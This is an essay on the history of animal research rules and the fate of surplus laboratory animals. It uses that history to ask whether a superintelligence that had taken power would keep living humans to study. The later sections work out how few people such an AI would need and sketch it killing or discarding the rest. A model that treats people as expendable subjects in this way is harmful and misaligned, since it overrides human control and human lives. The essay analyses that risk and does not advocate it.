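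The American law of 1966 was a response to the theft of pets for research. In 1965 a Dalmatian called Pepper disappeared from her family's farm in Pennsylvania and died in an experiment at a New York hospital. A congressman introduced a bill to regulate the trade in laboratory dogs and cats. The following February, *Life* magazine published photographs of starving dogs at a dealer's property in Maryland. Many people wrote to Congress, which passed the law that summer. It required dealers to have licences and set standards for the care of six kinds of animal, but it did not regulate experiments.

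*Analysis of Animal Research Ethics Committee Membership at American Institutions* traces review committees to 1985, when Congress and the Public Health Service made them compulsory after exposés of abuse at several well-known federally funded laboratories caused another scandal.

Public sympathy also helps explain which animals these laws leave out. In 1966, the public supported protecting dogs and cats. Far fewer people defended the mice, rats and birds that Congress excluded in 2002, and protecting them would have cost research institutions much more because there were so many of them.

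### The scientists behind the three Rs

The three Rs, by contrast, came from scientists. Peter Medawar, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on tissue grafts, chaired the committee that supervised Russell and Burch. Another member, William Lane-Petter, was secretary of the Research Defence Society, which existed to defend animal experiments. After 1980, scientists such as Michael Balls in Britain and Bert van Zutphen in the Netherlands set up training courses, research centres and international congresses devoted to the three Rs.

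But animal welfare advocates helped scientists produce the three Rs. UFAW, an animal welfare charity, had the idea for the study, and the Animal Welfare Institute, an American campaigning group, says it funded the five years of work behind the book. The institute's founder, Christine Stevens, advised Russell and Burch while they were writing and later became one of the main lobbyists for the 1966 law.

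Scientists were also slow to take up the idea. Russell recalls that the book seemed to get no response until 1978, and that the three Rs took off suddenly in about 1980. By then, campaigns against animal experiments had revived in Britain and the United States. In 1986 the three Rs entered the first European directive on laboratory animals. The timing suggests that many scientists adopted the principles when they needed to answer public criticism, though better cell cultures and computers had also made replacement more practical.

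Russell and Burch argued that humane methods also produce better science. They wrote that "the wages of inhumanity are paid in ambiguous or otherwise unsatisfactory experimental results". This made their principles much easier for researchers to accept than Cobbe's demands, because researchers would benefit too. The argument was therefore strongest for the measures that researchers had reason to adopt anyway.

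### Which limits cost the research something

The main rules of the EU directive can be sorted by what they do for research and what they take from it:

| Rule | What research gains | What it loses | Exemption on scientific grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use as few animals as the aim allows | Lower costs | Little | Not needed |
| Use a recognised method without animals | Often time and money | Familiar methods | No |
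| Use animals bred for science | Uniform animals with a known history | Cheap strays | Yes |
| Meet minimum standards of housing | Healthier animals | Space and money | Yes |
| Relieve pain | Less distress to distort results | Some results that the drugs would alter | Yes |
| Submit each project to evaluation | Sometimes a better design | Time, and the projects that fail | No |
| No severe pain that lasts and cannot be relieved | Little | Some studies of pain and disease | Only by the exception clause |
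| No great apes | Nothing | The closest stand-in for humans | Only by the exception clause |

Most of the first five rules help the research at least a little. When they hinder it, authorities routinely grant exemptions. Between 2018 and 2022, 21 of the 28 countries exempted laboratories from the normal standards of care to let them alter animals' diets, and 19 did so to let them keep animals alone for measurements. Fifteen allowed researchers to disrupt the animals' surroundings to cause stress.

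The rule on replacement has no exemption and needs none, because it applies only where the other method gives the result the researcher wants. Such methods are often welcome anyway. Russell quotes Richard Sykes, then chairman of the drug company GlaxoSmithKline, who said in 2001 that test-tube methods could provide in hours information that would have been slow or impossible to get from animals.

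The directive's preamble justifies project evaluation on moral and scientific grounds. A good reviewer may save a researcher from a useless experiment, but a quarter of decisions in 2022 took longer than 40 working days, and some projects never get approval.

The last two rules benefit researchers very little, and the European Union gives different reasons for them. It says that the pain ceiling exists "from an ethical standpoint", and that experiments on primates concern the public most. It also says laboratories should be allowed to find homes for dogs and cats after experiments, partly because the public is concerned about what happens to them.

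Even these limits may have required laboratories to give up less than it seems. European laboratories had already stopped using great apes before the ban took effect, so the ban mostly prevented a return to an old practice. The pain ceiling is open to interpretation. The clearest case of a limit that required giving something up is the ban on testing cosmetics on animals, which belongs to a separate body of EU law. Companies had used those tests for decades, and campaigners spent years pressing for the ban.

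Scientists have introduced many of the limits that improve their work, while public pressure has led to most of the limits that don't, although the scientists and the people applying that pressure have often overlapped. A keeper that cared only about its results, as a superintelligence might, would have its own reasons to adopt the limits that improve its work, but not the others.

European governments have also limited what public pressure can achieve in any one country. The directive rests on the EU's power to regulate its common market, and it aims partly to stop differences in national rules from becoming trade barriers. A country may keep stricter protections it had in November 2010, but the directive gives it no general right to add new ones. A country also may not block the sale of products that laboratories elsewhere in the EU have lawfully tested on animals. Campaigners have therefore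 taken their demands to the EU. After a citizens' initiative against animal testing for cosmetics, the European Commission promised a plan to eventually phase out animal tests of chemical safety.

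## What happens to the animals when the research no longer needs them

Laboratories have stopped needing particular animals several times since the 1960s, and the fates of those still alive have varied widely. Some hospitals released their frogs, many universities killed their mice, and the American government still pays to keep chimpanzees that have been out of invasive research for about a decade.

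### Frogs after the pregnancy test

From about 1940, hospitals in many countries kept African clawed frogs to test for pregnancy. A technician injected a woman's urine into a female frog. If the woman was pregnant, her urine contained human chorionic gonadotropin, a hormone that made the frog lay eggs, usually within a day. The frog survived, and the hospital could use it again.

In the 1960s manufacturers began selling pregnancy tests that detect the hormone with antibodies. *From Cereal Grains to Immunochemistry*, a history of the home pregnancy test, reports that some hospitals then released their unwanted frogs into the wild. *Extinction of an introduced warm-climate alien species, Xenopus laevis* (Tinsley, Stott and colleagues, 2015) reports that laboratory frogs and discarded pets helped found wild populations in at least eight places, including Chile, Japan and Britain.

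People first noticed the frogs in a Welsh valley in 1966. Tinsley's group marked about 2,000 of them there over 30 years, and some lived for more than 23 years. In 2010 the researchers expected to find several hundred but caught only one male. They think exceptionally cold, dry winters killed the rest. Nobody had paid to keep these frogs alive. The government's conservation agency paid trappers to catch a second population in Lincolnshire, and they removed 768 adults and young from one site in 2009.

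The released frogs may have carried a fungus that devastated native American frogs. The same history attributes the epidemic to them, citing Vredenburg, Felt and colleagues (2013), *Prevalence of Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis in Xenopus*, but that paper doesn't show that hospital frogs started it. The researchers tested preserved museum specimens and found the fungus in 3 of 23 clawed frogs from California, all three caught in 2001 or 2003. American bullfrogs are another possible source.

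Laboratories kept many clawed frogs because they found another use for them. Biologists studying how an egg develops into an animal already had a species that laid eggs on demand, and *Xenopus Resources*, a guide to the supply of these frogs, attributes their adoption in research to that availability. South Africa still exported more than 10,000 a year between 1998 and 2004, according to *Quantification of the trade in Xenopus laevis from South Africa*, and by then all of them came from the wild. European laboratories used 9,310 new ones in 2023.

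### The rabbit fever test

Even a sterile injected medicine can cause a fever, because it may contain fragments of dead bacteria. To check for these contaminants, called pyrogens, technicians inject a sample into a few restrained rabbits and record their temperatures for several hours.

The European Pharmacopoeia, which sets official quality standards for medicines, included this rabbit test in 1971. Its publisher, EDQM (2024), dates the first alternative to 1987. That test used horseshoe crab blood, which clots when it meets certain bacterial fragments. A test with human blood cells followed in 2010, and one with a laboratory-made copy of a protein from the crab's blood in 2020. The crab test replaced rabbits with another animal, although European law on animal experiments does not cover the crabs.

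Laboratories were slow to change, and in 2015 they still used about 50,000 rabbits for fever tests in the EU. European Commission figures show 29,815 uses in 2018 and 17,770 in 2023, a fall of 40%. Six countries accounted for nearly all the uses in 2023, and Spain alone for 41%. Germany had cut its uses by 89% in five years, while Ireland's rose from 145 to 1,834. The Irish increase in 2023 came from work to validate the replacement test.

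EDQM then removed the choice by deleting every reference to the rabbit test from the Pharmacopoeia's other texts, effective 1 July 2025, and scheduling the chapter that describes it for removal on 1 January 2026. *Pyrogenicity* (2026), an EDQM guidance page from that January, confirms that the rabbit test is no longer official. The test's removal came 39 years after the first alternative. Companies that sell medicines outside Europe may still need the test, and one estimate put worldwide use at about 400,000 rabbits a year.

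The European figures count uses and do not show what became of the rabbits afterwards. Breeders produce research rabbits to order, so as the test declined, they probably mostly supplied fewer rabbits for it, without anyone having to retire a colony. Rabbits as a whole did not benefit much, since European laboratories used 5% more new rabbits in 2023 than in 2018, many of them to make antibodies.

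### The American research chimpanzees

In 1986 NIH started a programme to breed chimpanzees, mainly because it expected to need them for AIDS research. The programme met its targets, and by 1997 its 315 breeding animals had produced 394 live births. These figures come from the National Research Council's *Chimpanzees in Research* (1997), which NIH commissioned when it realised it had too many chimpanzees.

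The demand never came, partly because chimpanzees can catch HIV but almost never become ill from it, which makes them poor models of human patients. Scientists also told the council's committee that it was hard to find out which animals were available, that private owners often charged over $50,000 for the use of one, and that government reviews discouraged applications. By 1997, six American institutions held about 1,500 chimpanzees.

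The committee advised a five-year halt to breeding chimpanzees and opposed killing them to control their numbers. It also proposed sanctuaries for chimpanzees no longer needed for research, and lifetime federal support for a core population of about 1,000. It made these recommendations partly because it thought that chimpanzees' likeness to humans gave the people who had used them a moral duty to provide long-term care, and that the public expected this.

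The National Research Council's other main reason for not killing surplus chimpanzees was that laboratories might need them again. Its members still expected equally important uses in the future. If laboratories killed the surplus, they could not quickly rebuild it, because nobody could legally import more chimpanzees from the wild, a generation takes about ten years, and scientists could not yet produce a chimpanzee from frozen embryos, sperm or eggs.

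One member, Williams-Blangero, dissented. In *Minority Statement*, she calculated that a chimpanzee cost $15 to $30 a day to keep, or about $161,000 to $322,000 over the life of a female born in 1995. At those daily rates, 1,500 chimpanzees cost $8 to $16 million a year. She argued that a manager with a limited budget might have to choose between keeping many animals in barely acceptable conditions and keeping fewer in good ones, and that killing some of the surplus would improve life for the rest. She also recommended considering final experiments on the animals to be killed, or sharing their tissue, to get the most scientific value from each.

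Her argument is hard to answer if the budget is fixed, but the budget turned out to depend on politics. In December 2000 Congress passed the *Chimpanzee Health Improvement, Maintenance, and Protection Act* (2000), which required a national sanctuary system to accept every surplus chimpanzee the government owned. Private owners could choose to hand theirs over too. In his *Statement by the President* (2000), President Clinton described the Act as affirming a "moral obligation" to surplus federal chimpanzees.

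The law bars the sanctuaries from killing a chimpanzee except in the animal's best interests. The U.S. Congress originally let approved researchers take a retired chimpanzee back out at their own expense, but it later removed that provision. The current text, reproduced by the Animal Legal & Historical Center, forbids discharging any chimpanzee from the sanctuary system.

Chimp Haven, a charity in Louisiana, runs the federal chimpanzee sanctuary, which took in its first two animals in 2005. The government pays most of the cost and the charity raises the rest. Congress had capped NIH's spending on sanctuary care at $30 million. Akst's *Chimp Retirement on Hold* describes how a budget dispute delayed changes to the cap and left 60 chimpanzees waiting to move. Congress eventually lifted the cap. Private donors paid for another large group, the 266 chimpanzees that a charity took over from the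 failing Coulston laboratory in New Mexico (*Chimps semi-retired*, The Scientist).

Research on chimpanzees continued for years after the law passed. In 2011 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, concluded that most of it had become unnecessary. In 2013 NIH decided to retire most of its chimpanzees but keep 50 in reserve for an emergency. Over the next two years it received only one request to study them, which the applicant withdrew (Grens, *Retirement for All NIH Chimps*). NIH gave up the reserve in 2015. Its stated reasons included the fall in demand, the 2011 report, and a government decision to classify captive chimpanzees as endangered, which gave them new legal protection.

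By then many of the chimpanzees were old and ill. NIH proposed leaving them where they were if a move would seriously damage their health, and more than 4,000 people commented. Some thought a frail chimpanzee was better off with familiar keepers and companions, while others thought a better life in the sanctuary was worth the risk of an earlier death. NIH decided to move each chimpanzee unless the journey would "severely and irreversibly accelerate deterioration" of its health.

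In 2019 NIH announced that 44 chimpanzees at Alamogordo, on an air force base in New Mexico, were too frail to move to a sanctuary. Michigan Public (2022) reported that about 85 chimpanzees remained across all NIH sites in early 2022, including nine that were probably healthy enough to travel but were bonded to a sicker companion. Animal welfare groups sued, and a federal judge ruled in December 2022 that leaving the chimpanzees behind broke the sanctuary law, according to Humane World Action Fund (2024), an organisation involved in the case. NIH dropped its appeal in March 2024 but still did not move them.

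NIH changed its mind that November because the chimpanzees' long-serving keepers were about to retire and would be hard to replace. Michigan Public's *Aging former research chimps move to Chimp Haven* (2025) reports that one chimpanzee died on the way, probably from the anaesthetic, while the other 21 entered their crates without anaesthetic and reached the sanctuary safely. Half of the 44 that NIH had judged too frail to move in 2019 were no longer at Alamogordo, presumably because they had died there. Two of the survivors, both in their fifties, joined a group with females, apparently for the first time since their capture.

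On 18 November 2026 NIH announced that the last chimpanzees it owns outside the sanctuary in Louisiana would start moving there from a centre in Bastrop, Texas, in early 2027, according to Newsroom America's *NIH to Move Last Remaining Owned Chimpanzees from Texas Center to Louisiana* (2026). There are 33 of them, according to the American Anti-Vivisection Society's *Last of NIH chimps headed for sanctuary* (2026). NIH had promised to retire them eleven years earlier. The promise doesn't cover privately owned chimpanzees, and Project R&R, a campaign against chimpanzee research, lists some at Emory University's primate centre in Georgia.

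Chimp Haven does not breed its residents, and NIH never resumed its breeding programme, so the population of retired research chimpanzees will die out, probably within a few decades.

### Mice in the 2020 shutdowns

In March 2020, universities closed most of their laboratories to slow the spread of Covid-19. The mice still needed food, water and clean cages, and universities feared that too many of their caretakers would fall ill. Many universities told researchers to stop breeding mice, choose the ones they could not do without and kill many of the others. *Science* reported that month that American laboratories were killing thousands of mice. There is no national total because the United States does not count its laboratory mice.

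Researchers still needed these kinds of mice and expected to resume work within months. They could kill so many because they could replace them. They could reorder common strains from a breeder. For a line that existed only in their own laboratory, they could keep a few breeding pairs or rely on frozen sperm, eggs or embryos.

Freezing sperm is usually the cheapest method. A technician kills one or two males, collects their sperm and mixes it with a protective solution, often sugar and skimmed milk. The solution draws water out of the cells, which reduces the ice that can form inside and tear them. The technician seals the mixture in thin straws, cools them in nitrogen vapour and stores them in liquid nitrogen at −196 °C. At that temperature chemical change practically stops, so the sperm can last for decades.

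To revive the line, the laboratory thaws a straw of sperm and uses it to fertilise eggs from ordinary females of the same inbred strain. By the next day, each fertilised egg has divided into two cells. A technician places these embryos in a surrogate mother who has mated with a sterile male, because mating prepares her body for pregnancy. She gives birth about three weeks later.

Sperm carries only half of a mouse's genes, so if the frozen line had two altered copies of a gene, each pup in the first litter has only one. Producing pups with two copies takes another generation, which brings the total time from thawing to about three months. Laboratories can avoid the extra generation by freezing embryos whose parents both come from the line, but to get the embryos they give females hormones to make them release more eggs, mate them and usually kill them.

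Frozen storage costs much less than keeping living animals. If a cage costs a dollar a day, a line that occupies five cages costs about $1,800 a year, whereas one tank of liquid nitrogen can hold thousands of lines. Stock centres also keep clawed frogs this way. Freezing preserves a line's combination of genes but not the mice that carried it, so when a researcher revived a line after the shutdown, the animals were new even though the line kept its name.

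### Dogs and monkeys left over by closures

Laboratories and breeders sometimes close while other researchers still want their animals. In 2022 the American government sued Envigo, which bred beagles for research in Virginia, over the neglect of its dogs. The company agreed to close the site, and about 4,000 beagles went to shelters and then to private homes instead of to laboratories. The Humane Society of the United States organised the transfers, and charities and adopters paid for most of the dogs' care. In 2024 two Envigo companies pleaded guilty to animal welfare and water pollution offences in a settlement worth more than $35 million.

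Several American states require laboratories to offer healthy dogs and cats for adoption after experiments. Beagles are fairly easy to place, since breeders chose them for their small size and mild temper, and many families want a dog. Few people can safely keep a macaque, which bites, may live for 30 years, and can carry a herpes virus that is often fatal to humans.

Monkeys from a closed laboratory have tended to go to another laboratory. When Harvard shut its primate centre in 2015, most of its roughly 2,000 monkeys moved to other research centres. In 2023 Charles River, a large testing company, had about 1,000 Cambodian macaques in the United States that it could not use, because officials suspected that traders had caught some of them in the wild. The company kept housing them during the investigation. In November 2025 *Science* reported that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention,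 the American public health agency, would end its monkey research, which left the future of about 200 macaques uncertain.

A much larger group, about 5,000 monkeys, lives at the Oregon National Primate Research Center. In January 2026, the board of OHSU, the university that runs the centre, reviewed a report to the state legislature about it, and in February the board voted to open talks with NIH about turning the centre into a sanctuary (OHSU, 2026). The sanctuary would need long-term funding for more than three times as many animals as there were chimpanzees in American laboratories in 1997.

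### What decided between killing, freezing and retirement

Killing or freezing the animals is cheaper in nearly every case. Animals have been retired where someone outside the laboratory was willing to pay, or could make the keeper pay. Congress did this for chimpanzees and adopters did it for beagles, although NIH left some chimpanzees behind even after a court found that this was illegal. The German retirement homes for mice are a small exception, and opened under threat of prosecution.

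The chimpanzees' likeness to humans clearly helped them, although it had also brought them into laboratories. There were also few enough of them that NIH could afford to retire them. It could retire about 300 chimpanzees over a decade, but European laboratories alone breed and kill 7.7 million unused mice in a year. Mice would be far harder to retire even if the public cared about them as much.

Another argument for keeping the surplus chimpanzees alive in 1997 was that future research might need them and researchers could not replace them from frozen embryos, which they had failed to revive. By 2015 NIH no longer expected to need chimpanzees, so this argument no longer applied. The chimpanzees survived because a law and a sanctuary already protected them. If the freezing methods had worked in 1997, the committee would have had only its moral argument against killing them.

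Retired chimpanzees live out their lives but leave no descendants, while a frozen mouse line can continue indefinitely even after laboratories have killed every mouse in it. Someone who hopes to survive personally as an object of study needs the chimpanzees' outcome, which depended on people who had power over the researchers. Babies have been born from frozen human embryos since the 1980s, so a superintelligence that wanted only to keep the option of studying humans later would be in a position more like a mouse laboratory's than NIH's in 1997. It would still need surrogate mothers or a machine to replace them.

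### Official plans to replace animals

In April 2025 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States, published a plan to make animal safety studies the exception within three to five years. The plan began with monoclonal antibodies, a large group of drugs that each bind to one target in the body. Companies often test these drugs on monkeys because other animals lack a similar enough target, and testing one drug can require more than 100 monkeys. That December the FDA proposed letting companies shorten or skip six-month monkey studies for some of these drugs.

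That same April, NIH announced that it would set up an office to develop and promote methods that do not use animals. In July it said it would stop issuing calls for proposals that were open only to animal studies. Scientists could still apply for money to use animals.

Britain followed in November 2025 with a strategy that aims to end some animal tests for skin and eye irritation by the end of 2026, and to reduce the use of dogs and primates in studies of how drugs move through the body by at least 35% by 2030. British procedures on both dogs and primates rose in 2025, but the strategy appeared too late in the year for those figures to show whether it works.

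The EU's roadmap promises to replace animals in chemical safety tests, but uses of animals to satisfy laws on industrial chemicals rose by 41% between 2018 and 2023, to 174,634. The European Commission suspects that the rise came from a drive to check old safety files, which led EU regulators to demand tests that companies should have done earlier. It doesn't think that new rules or more new chemicals were the cause.

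Animal use fell faster in other areas. Over the same five years, uses to meet European laws on human medicines fell by 52%, and uses for safety tests of food and animal feed fell by 85%. The steepest falls came before any of the 2025 plans, as regulators accepted alternatives one test at a time. By late 2026 the plans had changed some rules and funding, but the official counts did not yet cover enough time to show how many animals the plans had spared.

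The new methods include human cells grown into small versions of organs, and chips that pass fluid over living tissue to imitate blood flow. The FDA's plan also relies on AI models that predict whether a substance is poisonous. Developers train these models on the structures of thousands of chemicals and the results of past tests. A trained model compares a new chemical's features with those of known chemicals and estimates the chance of each kind of harm.

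In 2018 the toxicologist Thomas Hartung and his colleagues reported that their model matched the animal result 87% of the time on average across nine common tests. Repeating the animal test gave the same result only about 81% of the time. The tests mostly covered fairly simple harms, such as skin or eye irritation. Predicting cancer or damage to an unborn child is harder, because many more steps lie between the chemical and the harm.

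Much of the accuracy of models of this kind also comes from data on animals that laboratories have already used. There is little relevant data for a chemical unlike any in the records, so a regulator may still ask for tests on rats.

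## How many subjects a research interest requires

When researchers still need living animals, they often use only a few dozen in an experiment. In research on ageing muscle, teams typically use five or six mice per group and some use 10 to 15, according to *Skeletal muscle as an experimental model of choice to study tissue aging*. If a superintelligence could learn what it wanted from groups this small, it might preserve the human species out of interest but save almost nobody now alive.

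### How experimenters set the size of a group

Experimenters usually calculate the number before they start. The rule of thumb with a factor of 16 is a rounded version of a more general formula, which Zhang and Hartmann (2023), in *How to calculate sample size in animal and human studies*, give for a comparison of two equal groups:

n ≈ 2(z₁ + z₂)² ÷ d²

Here n is again the number of subjects in each group, but d is now the effect size, which is the difference the experimenter wants to detect divided by the standard deviation. The average treated animal scores higher than 84% of untreated ones if d is 1, but only 54% if d is 0.1.

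The two z values limit the risk of being misled by chance. Even if a treatment does nothing, the averages of the two groups will differ a little. The standard error is the typical size of this chance difference. In 5% of experiments with a useless treatment, the averages differ by more than 1.96 standard errors, so experimenters who accept a 5% risk of a false alarm require a difference at least that large and set z₁ to 1.96.

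If the treatment works, luck can also shrink the measured difference and hide the effect. An experiment's power is its chance of detecting a real effect. Power is customarily set at 80%, which requires the true difference to be 0.84 standard errors above the threshold, so z₂ is 0.84.

The true difference must therefore be about 2.8 standard errors. With n animals in each group, the standard error is the standard deviation times √(2/n), so d has to be at least 2.8 × √(2/n). Solving for n gives 15.7 divided by d², or about 16 animals per group when d is 1, 63 when d is 0.5, and 1,570 when d is 0.1.

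Zhang and Hartmann apply the method to a drug for mice with diseased livers. In an earlier study, treated mice had 143 milligrams of fat per gram of liver and untreated mice had 193, with a standard deviation of about 52. The effect size, d, is therefore 0.96. Software that is slightly more exact than the formula gives 19 mice per group. Ten per group would be enough for a marker of inflammation, on which the drug had a stronger effect.

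Human trials usually need more subjects than animal studies because the effects are smaller relative to the variation between people. Doctors who tested an antibiotic for irritable bowel syndrome expected 55% of treated patients and 40% of the others to improve, so they needed 286 people per group for 95% power. Many animal studies need fewer subjects because they use inbred animals, which vary less, according to *Sample size, power and effect size revisited*. A superintelligence could likewise use smaller groups of humans by cloning people, unless it wanted to know how people differ.

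### Why each further subject teaches less

An experimenter who wants to detect an effect half as large needs four times as many subjects, because the error in an average equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of subjects. A researcher with 16 subjects needs 64 to halve the error and 256 to halve it again. Adding an eleventh subject to a group of ten reduces the error by about 5%, whereas adding one to a group of 1,000 reduces it by 0.05%.

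In *Current sample size conventions*, the statistician Bacchetti (2010) argues that the value of a study flattens out in much the same way, so a study with half the subjects keeps more than half its value. He therefore criticizes the convention of 80% power, since no particular number separates a good study from a worthless one. The standard deviation is also hard to guess in advance, so figures such as 16 and 63 are rough guides. Bacchetti cites a check of trials in four leading medical journals, in which errors in this guess had made the sample size wrong by more than a factor of two in over half of cases, and by more than a factor of five in about a quarter.

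Neuroscientists who record from the brains of awake monkeys generally use just two, and they have a saying, "One monkey is an anecdote, two monkeys are perpetual truth". Fries and Maris (2021) show in *What to do if N is two?* that an effect found in both monkeys lets researchers be confident only that at least 18% of all monkeys have it. To conclude that at least half do, they need five monkeys that all show it, and for at least 90% they need 30.

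Fries and Maris nevertheless want journals to accept studies of a single animal, because one animal can be enough to show that something is possible. One talking dog, for example, would show that a dog can talk. A superintelligence that wanted to know whether humans can do something might likewise need only one human.

### How many animals keep a line going

An interest that lasts for centuries needs subjects who reproduce. Small colonies lose genetic variation because chance decides which gene copies parents pass on. If N animals breed, they carry 2N copies of each gene. Two copies picked at random from the next generation have a 1 in 2N chance of coming from the same parental copy, in which case they are identical. The usual measure of variation is the chance that two random copies differ, and it shrinks by 1/(2N) every generation. After t generations, the share left is

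(1 − 1/(2N))^t

Over 100 generations, or about 2,500 years for humans, a population with N = 50 keeps about 37% of its original genetic variation, compared with about 90% for N = 500 and about 99% for N = 5,000. The second tenfold increase in N therefore adds much less to the variation kept than the first.

*Quantification of cerivastatin toxicity supports organismal performance assays as an effective tool*, a drug safety study, applies the formula to a colony of house mice descended from 157 wild ones. The number of successful breeders had once fallen to 44. Using that figure for all 12 generations, the researchers estimated that the colony had lost 12.8% of its variation.

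N is the effective number, the size of an idealised population, with equal chances of leaving young, that would lose variation at the same rate as the real one. It is usually much smaller than a head count because many animals never breed and a few leave many offspring. *Minimum viable population size and population growth rate of freshwater fishes* cites an average, across 102 species, of roughly one effective breeder for every ten animals. At that ratio, an effective number of 500 would take about 5,000 animals.

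Conservationists have long held that a population needs an effective number of 50 to prevent rapid inbreeding in the short term and 500 to keep adapting in the long term. Some now want to double both, according to *Estimating the Effective Population Size Across Space and Time*, a study of chimpanzees in Guinea-Bissau. The long-term effective number would then be 1,000, which means a head count of about 10,000. But people maintain many domestic populations with far fewer breeding animals. *Modelling breeding strategies against genetic defects in a vulnerable cattle breed* reports that hardly any livestock breed has an effective number of 1,000, and puts the Swedish Mountain breed at around 130.

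Keepers can maintain a population with fewer animals than it would need in the wild because they choose which ones breed. The Jackson Laboratory keeps a deliberately varied population, the Diversity Outbred mice, with 175 core breeding pairs. In each generation, staff take one male and one female from each of 175 family lines and pair them at random, avoiding siblings, so that no family takes over. In *Diversity Outbred Mice at 21*, Chesler, Gatti and colleagues (2016) expected that it would take hundreds of generations for chance alone to change this population much.

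One laboratory colony nearly lost some of its genetic variation because one version of a gene passed into more eggs than chance would predict. That version rose from an expected 12.5% of copies to over 60% by the twelfth generation, and removing it took about ten generations of selective breeding. A small colony can last a long time, but someone has to keep checking its genes.

Small colonies also lose rare gene versions faster than the formula suggests. *Selective breeding and selection mapping using a novel wild-derived heterogeneous stock* describes a simulation of 16 breeding pairs of mice descended from eight strains. After 12 generations, nearly 60% of the genetic sites had lost at least one version, although the formula predicts a loss of only about 17% of the colony's overall variation. Frozen sperm can restore variation that a colony has lost. *Modelling Genetic Benefits and Financial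 Costs of Integrating Biobanking* models koala colonies whose keepers use sperm from the founding males in every generation for a century.

Researchers often accept much less genetic variation than conservationists want. The four most cited outbred mouse stocks all descend from two males and seven females imported to New York in 1926, according to *Protein coding variation in the J:ARC and J:DO outbred laboratory mouse stocks*. *Continued collaboration of ex situ and in situ programs is critical* gives the stricter zoo standard as keeping 90% of wild genetic diversity for 100 years. But a century is only about four human generations, so an effective population of about 20 people would meet that standard.

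### A rough estimate for humans

Suppose a superintelligence kept 5,000 people. Even if they bred as unevenly as wild animals, their effective number would be about 500, enough to keep 90% of their genetic variation for 2,500 years. They could also take part in many experiments at once:

| Effect size (d) | People in both groups | Experiments that 5,000 people could fill at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 156 |
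| 0.5 | 126 | 39 |
| 0.1 | 3,140 | 1 |

Five thousand people is about one in every 1.6 million alive today. If the superintelligence chose them evenly from around the world, it would take five or six from a city the size of London.

This assumes that people are fit for another experiment after the first, which laboratory animals rarely are. A superintelligence that ran one fatal experiment on 126 people every week would need about 6,600 births a year to replace them. At 40 births per 1,000 people a year, close to the highest national rates today, this requires a population of about 160,000. That is 32 times the first estimate, but still only one person in 50,000.

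### What would require more people

A group of a few thousand people includes very few with rare traits. If one person in 100,000 has a trait, a random group of 5,000 has about a 5% chance of including anyone with it. The group would need about 300,000 people for a 95% chance.

Even a much larger group does not include all human variety. UK Biobank is a research database of about half a million British volunteers. Carss, Halldorsson and colleagues (2025), in *Whole-genome sequencing of 490,640 UK Biobank participants*, counted the genetic variants in random samples ranging from 1,000 people to nearly the whole group. Larger samples revealed no more common variants (frequency above 1%), but the count of the rarest (1 in 100,000 or less) was still rising substantially at the largest sample size. And 93.5% of the volunteers had European ancestry, so many variants found elsewhere were probably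 missing.

Some conditions are too rare to study even in a database of that size. People with two faulty copies of the gene for Nav1.7, a channel that pain nerves need to fire, may feel no pain. In *NaV1.7, 1.8 and 1.9 mutations linked to painful channelopathies*, Newton, Charman and colleagues (2026) searched UK Biobank and found 723 people with one disabled copy of this gene, but reported none with two.

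The search also exposed a likely error. Earlier studies had blamed 59 other mutations in the same gene for severe pain, mostly after finding them in patients, and so had missed the healthy carriers. Newton and colleagues found 20 of the mutations in the database, and the carriers they could test were no more likely than other people to have chronic pain.

Rare traits are therefore a good reason to examine many people but a weaker reason to keep them all, because a superintelligence could read everyone's genome once and then keep only the people with unusual genomes. It could also create a known mutation, as laboratories do in mice.

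Research on cities and economies needs large numbers of people for a different reason. Fries and Maris point out that 100 neurons from one monkey are a sample of that monkey's neurons, not of monkeys. Similarly, a million people in one city are only one observation about cities. Comparing two groups of 16 cities, each with a million people, would take 32 million people, or 0.4% of humanity. Comparing two groups of 16 average-sized countries would take about 1.3 billion.

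Musk's curious AI wants to see what humanity becomes, and there is only one humanity to observe. Five thousand people could not run a world economy or keep thousands of languages alive, so reducing humanity to that number would destroy much of what the AI wants to see. This is probably the best scientific reason to keep billions of people, but it applies only if the AI is interested in civilisation at its present scale, rather than in human nature or how small societies develop.

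### What the low cost implies

A superintelligence might also have little need to limit how many humans it keeps. Scientists limit the number of animals they use because animals cost money and, in many countries, because the law requires it. Eight billion human bodies, at about 100 watts each, use roughly one part in 500 trillion of the Sun's output. Growing their food takes far more energy, but still a tiny fraction of that output.

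In the 2012 LessWrong discussion, one participant agreed that a superintelligence might study humans to predict hostile aliens, but thought this would probably take only a tiny portion of an interstellar civilisation's resources. The participant expected diminishing returns, with each additional unit of resources put into modelling aliens yielding fewer insights, especially ones the civilisation could act on.

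That reply helps both sides. If study takes so few resources, even a slight interest in humans could be enough to justify it. But it takes few resources because additional ones soon stop helping, and for the same reason it needs few people. *An appeal to AI superintelligence*, a LessWrong post arguing against preserving humanity, accepts some of the arguments for keeping humans but notes that they do not require anywhere near the present number.

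A superintelligence would not have a scientific reason to keep billions of people just because doing so took few of its resources. Mice are cheap to keep, and laboratories still kill most of the ones they don't need. The people a superintelligence did not need for research might survive if it left them alone, but that would depend on whether it had another use for their planet.

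## Whether a superintelligence would need living humans to study

The hope that a superintelligence would keep humans to study them depends on at least five premises:

1. It would want to learn about minds or about its own origins.
2. Humans would be among the best things to study.
3. It would need living humans, because records or simulations would not be enough.
4. Its interest would last.
5. Its interest would outweigh other uses of the same matter and energy.

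The argument works only if all five premises are true. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole argument about 33%. At 60% each, the figure drops to about 8%. These figures are not the chance that humanity survives, since a superintelligence might spare people for reasons unrelated to study.

### Learning without curiosity

A planner achieves more of its goals if it understands the world, including the other minds in it. A superintelligence would have to predict humans at first, then perhaps rival AIs, and possibly aliens much later. Its own history would be its only example of how machines like it come to exist. If it developed from a language model, it would also have learned from human writing, so studying humans might help it understand its own oddities.

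In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published a book arguing that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. In *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, an online supplement answering a common objection, they accept that a superintelligence would investigate the world but doubt that it would feel curious. Evolution gave animals an urge to explore because knowledge is often useful in ways an animal can't foresee. A machine could get the same benefit without enjoying exploration, by estimating the value of information, which is how much better it expects its results to be if it finds something out before acting. It might check every strange noise, dig up odd patches of ground only when digging takes little effort, and set aside time for apparently pointless questions because a few of them have proved useful before.

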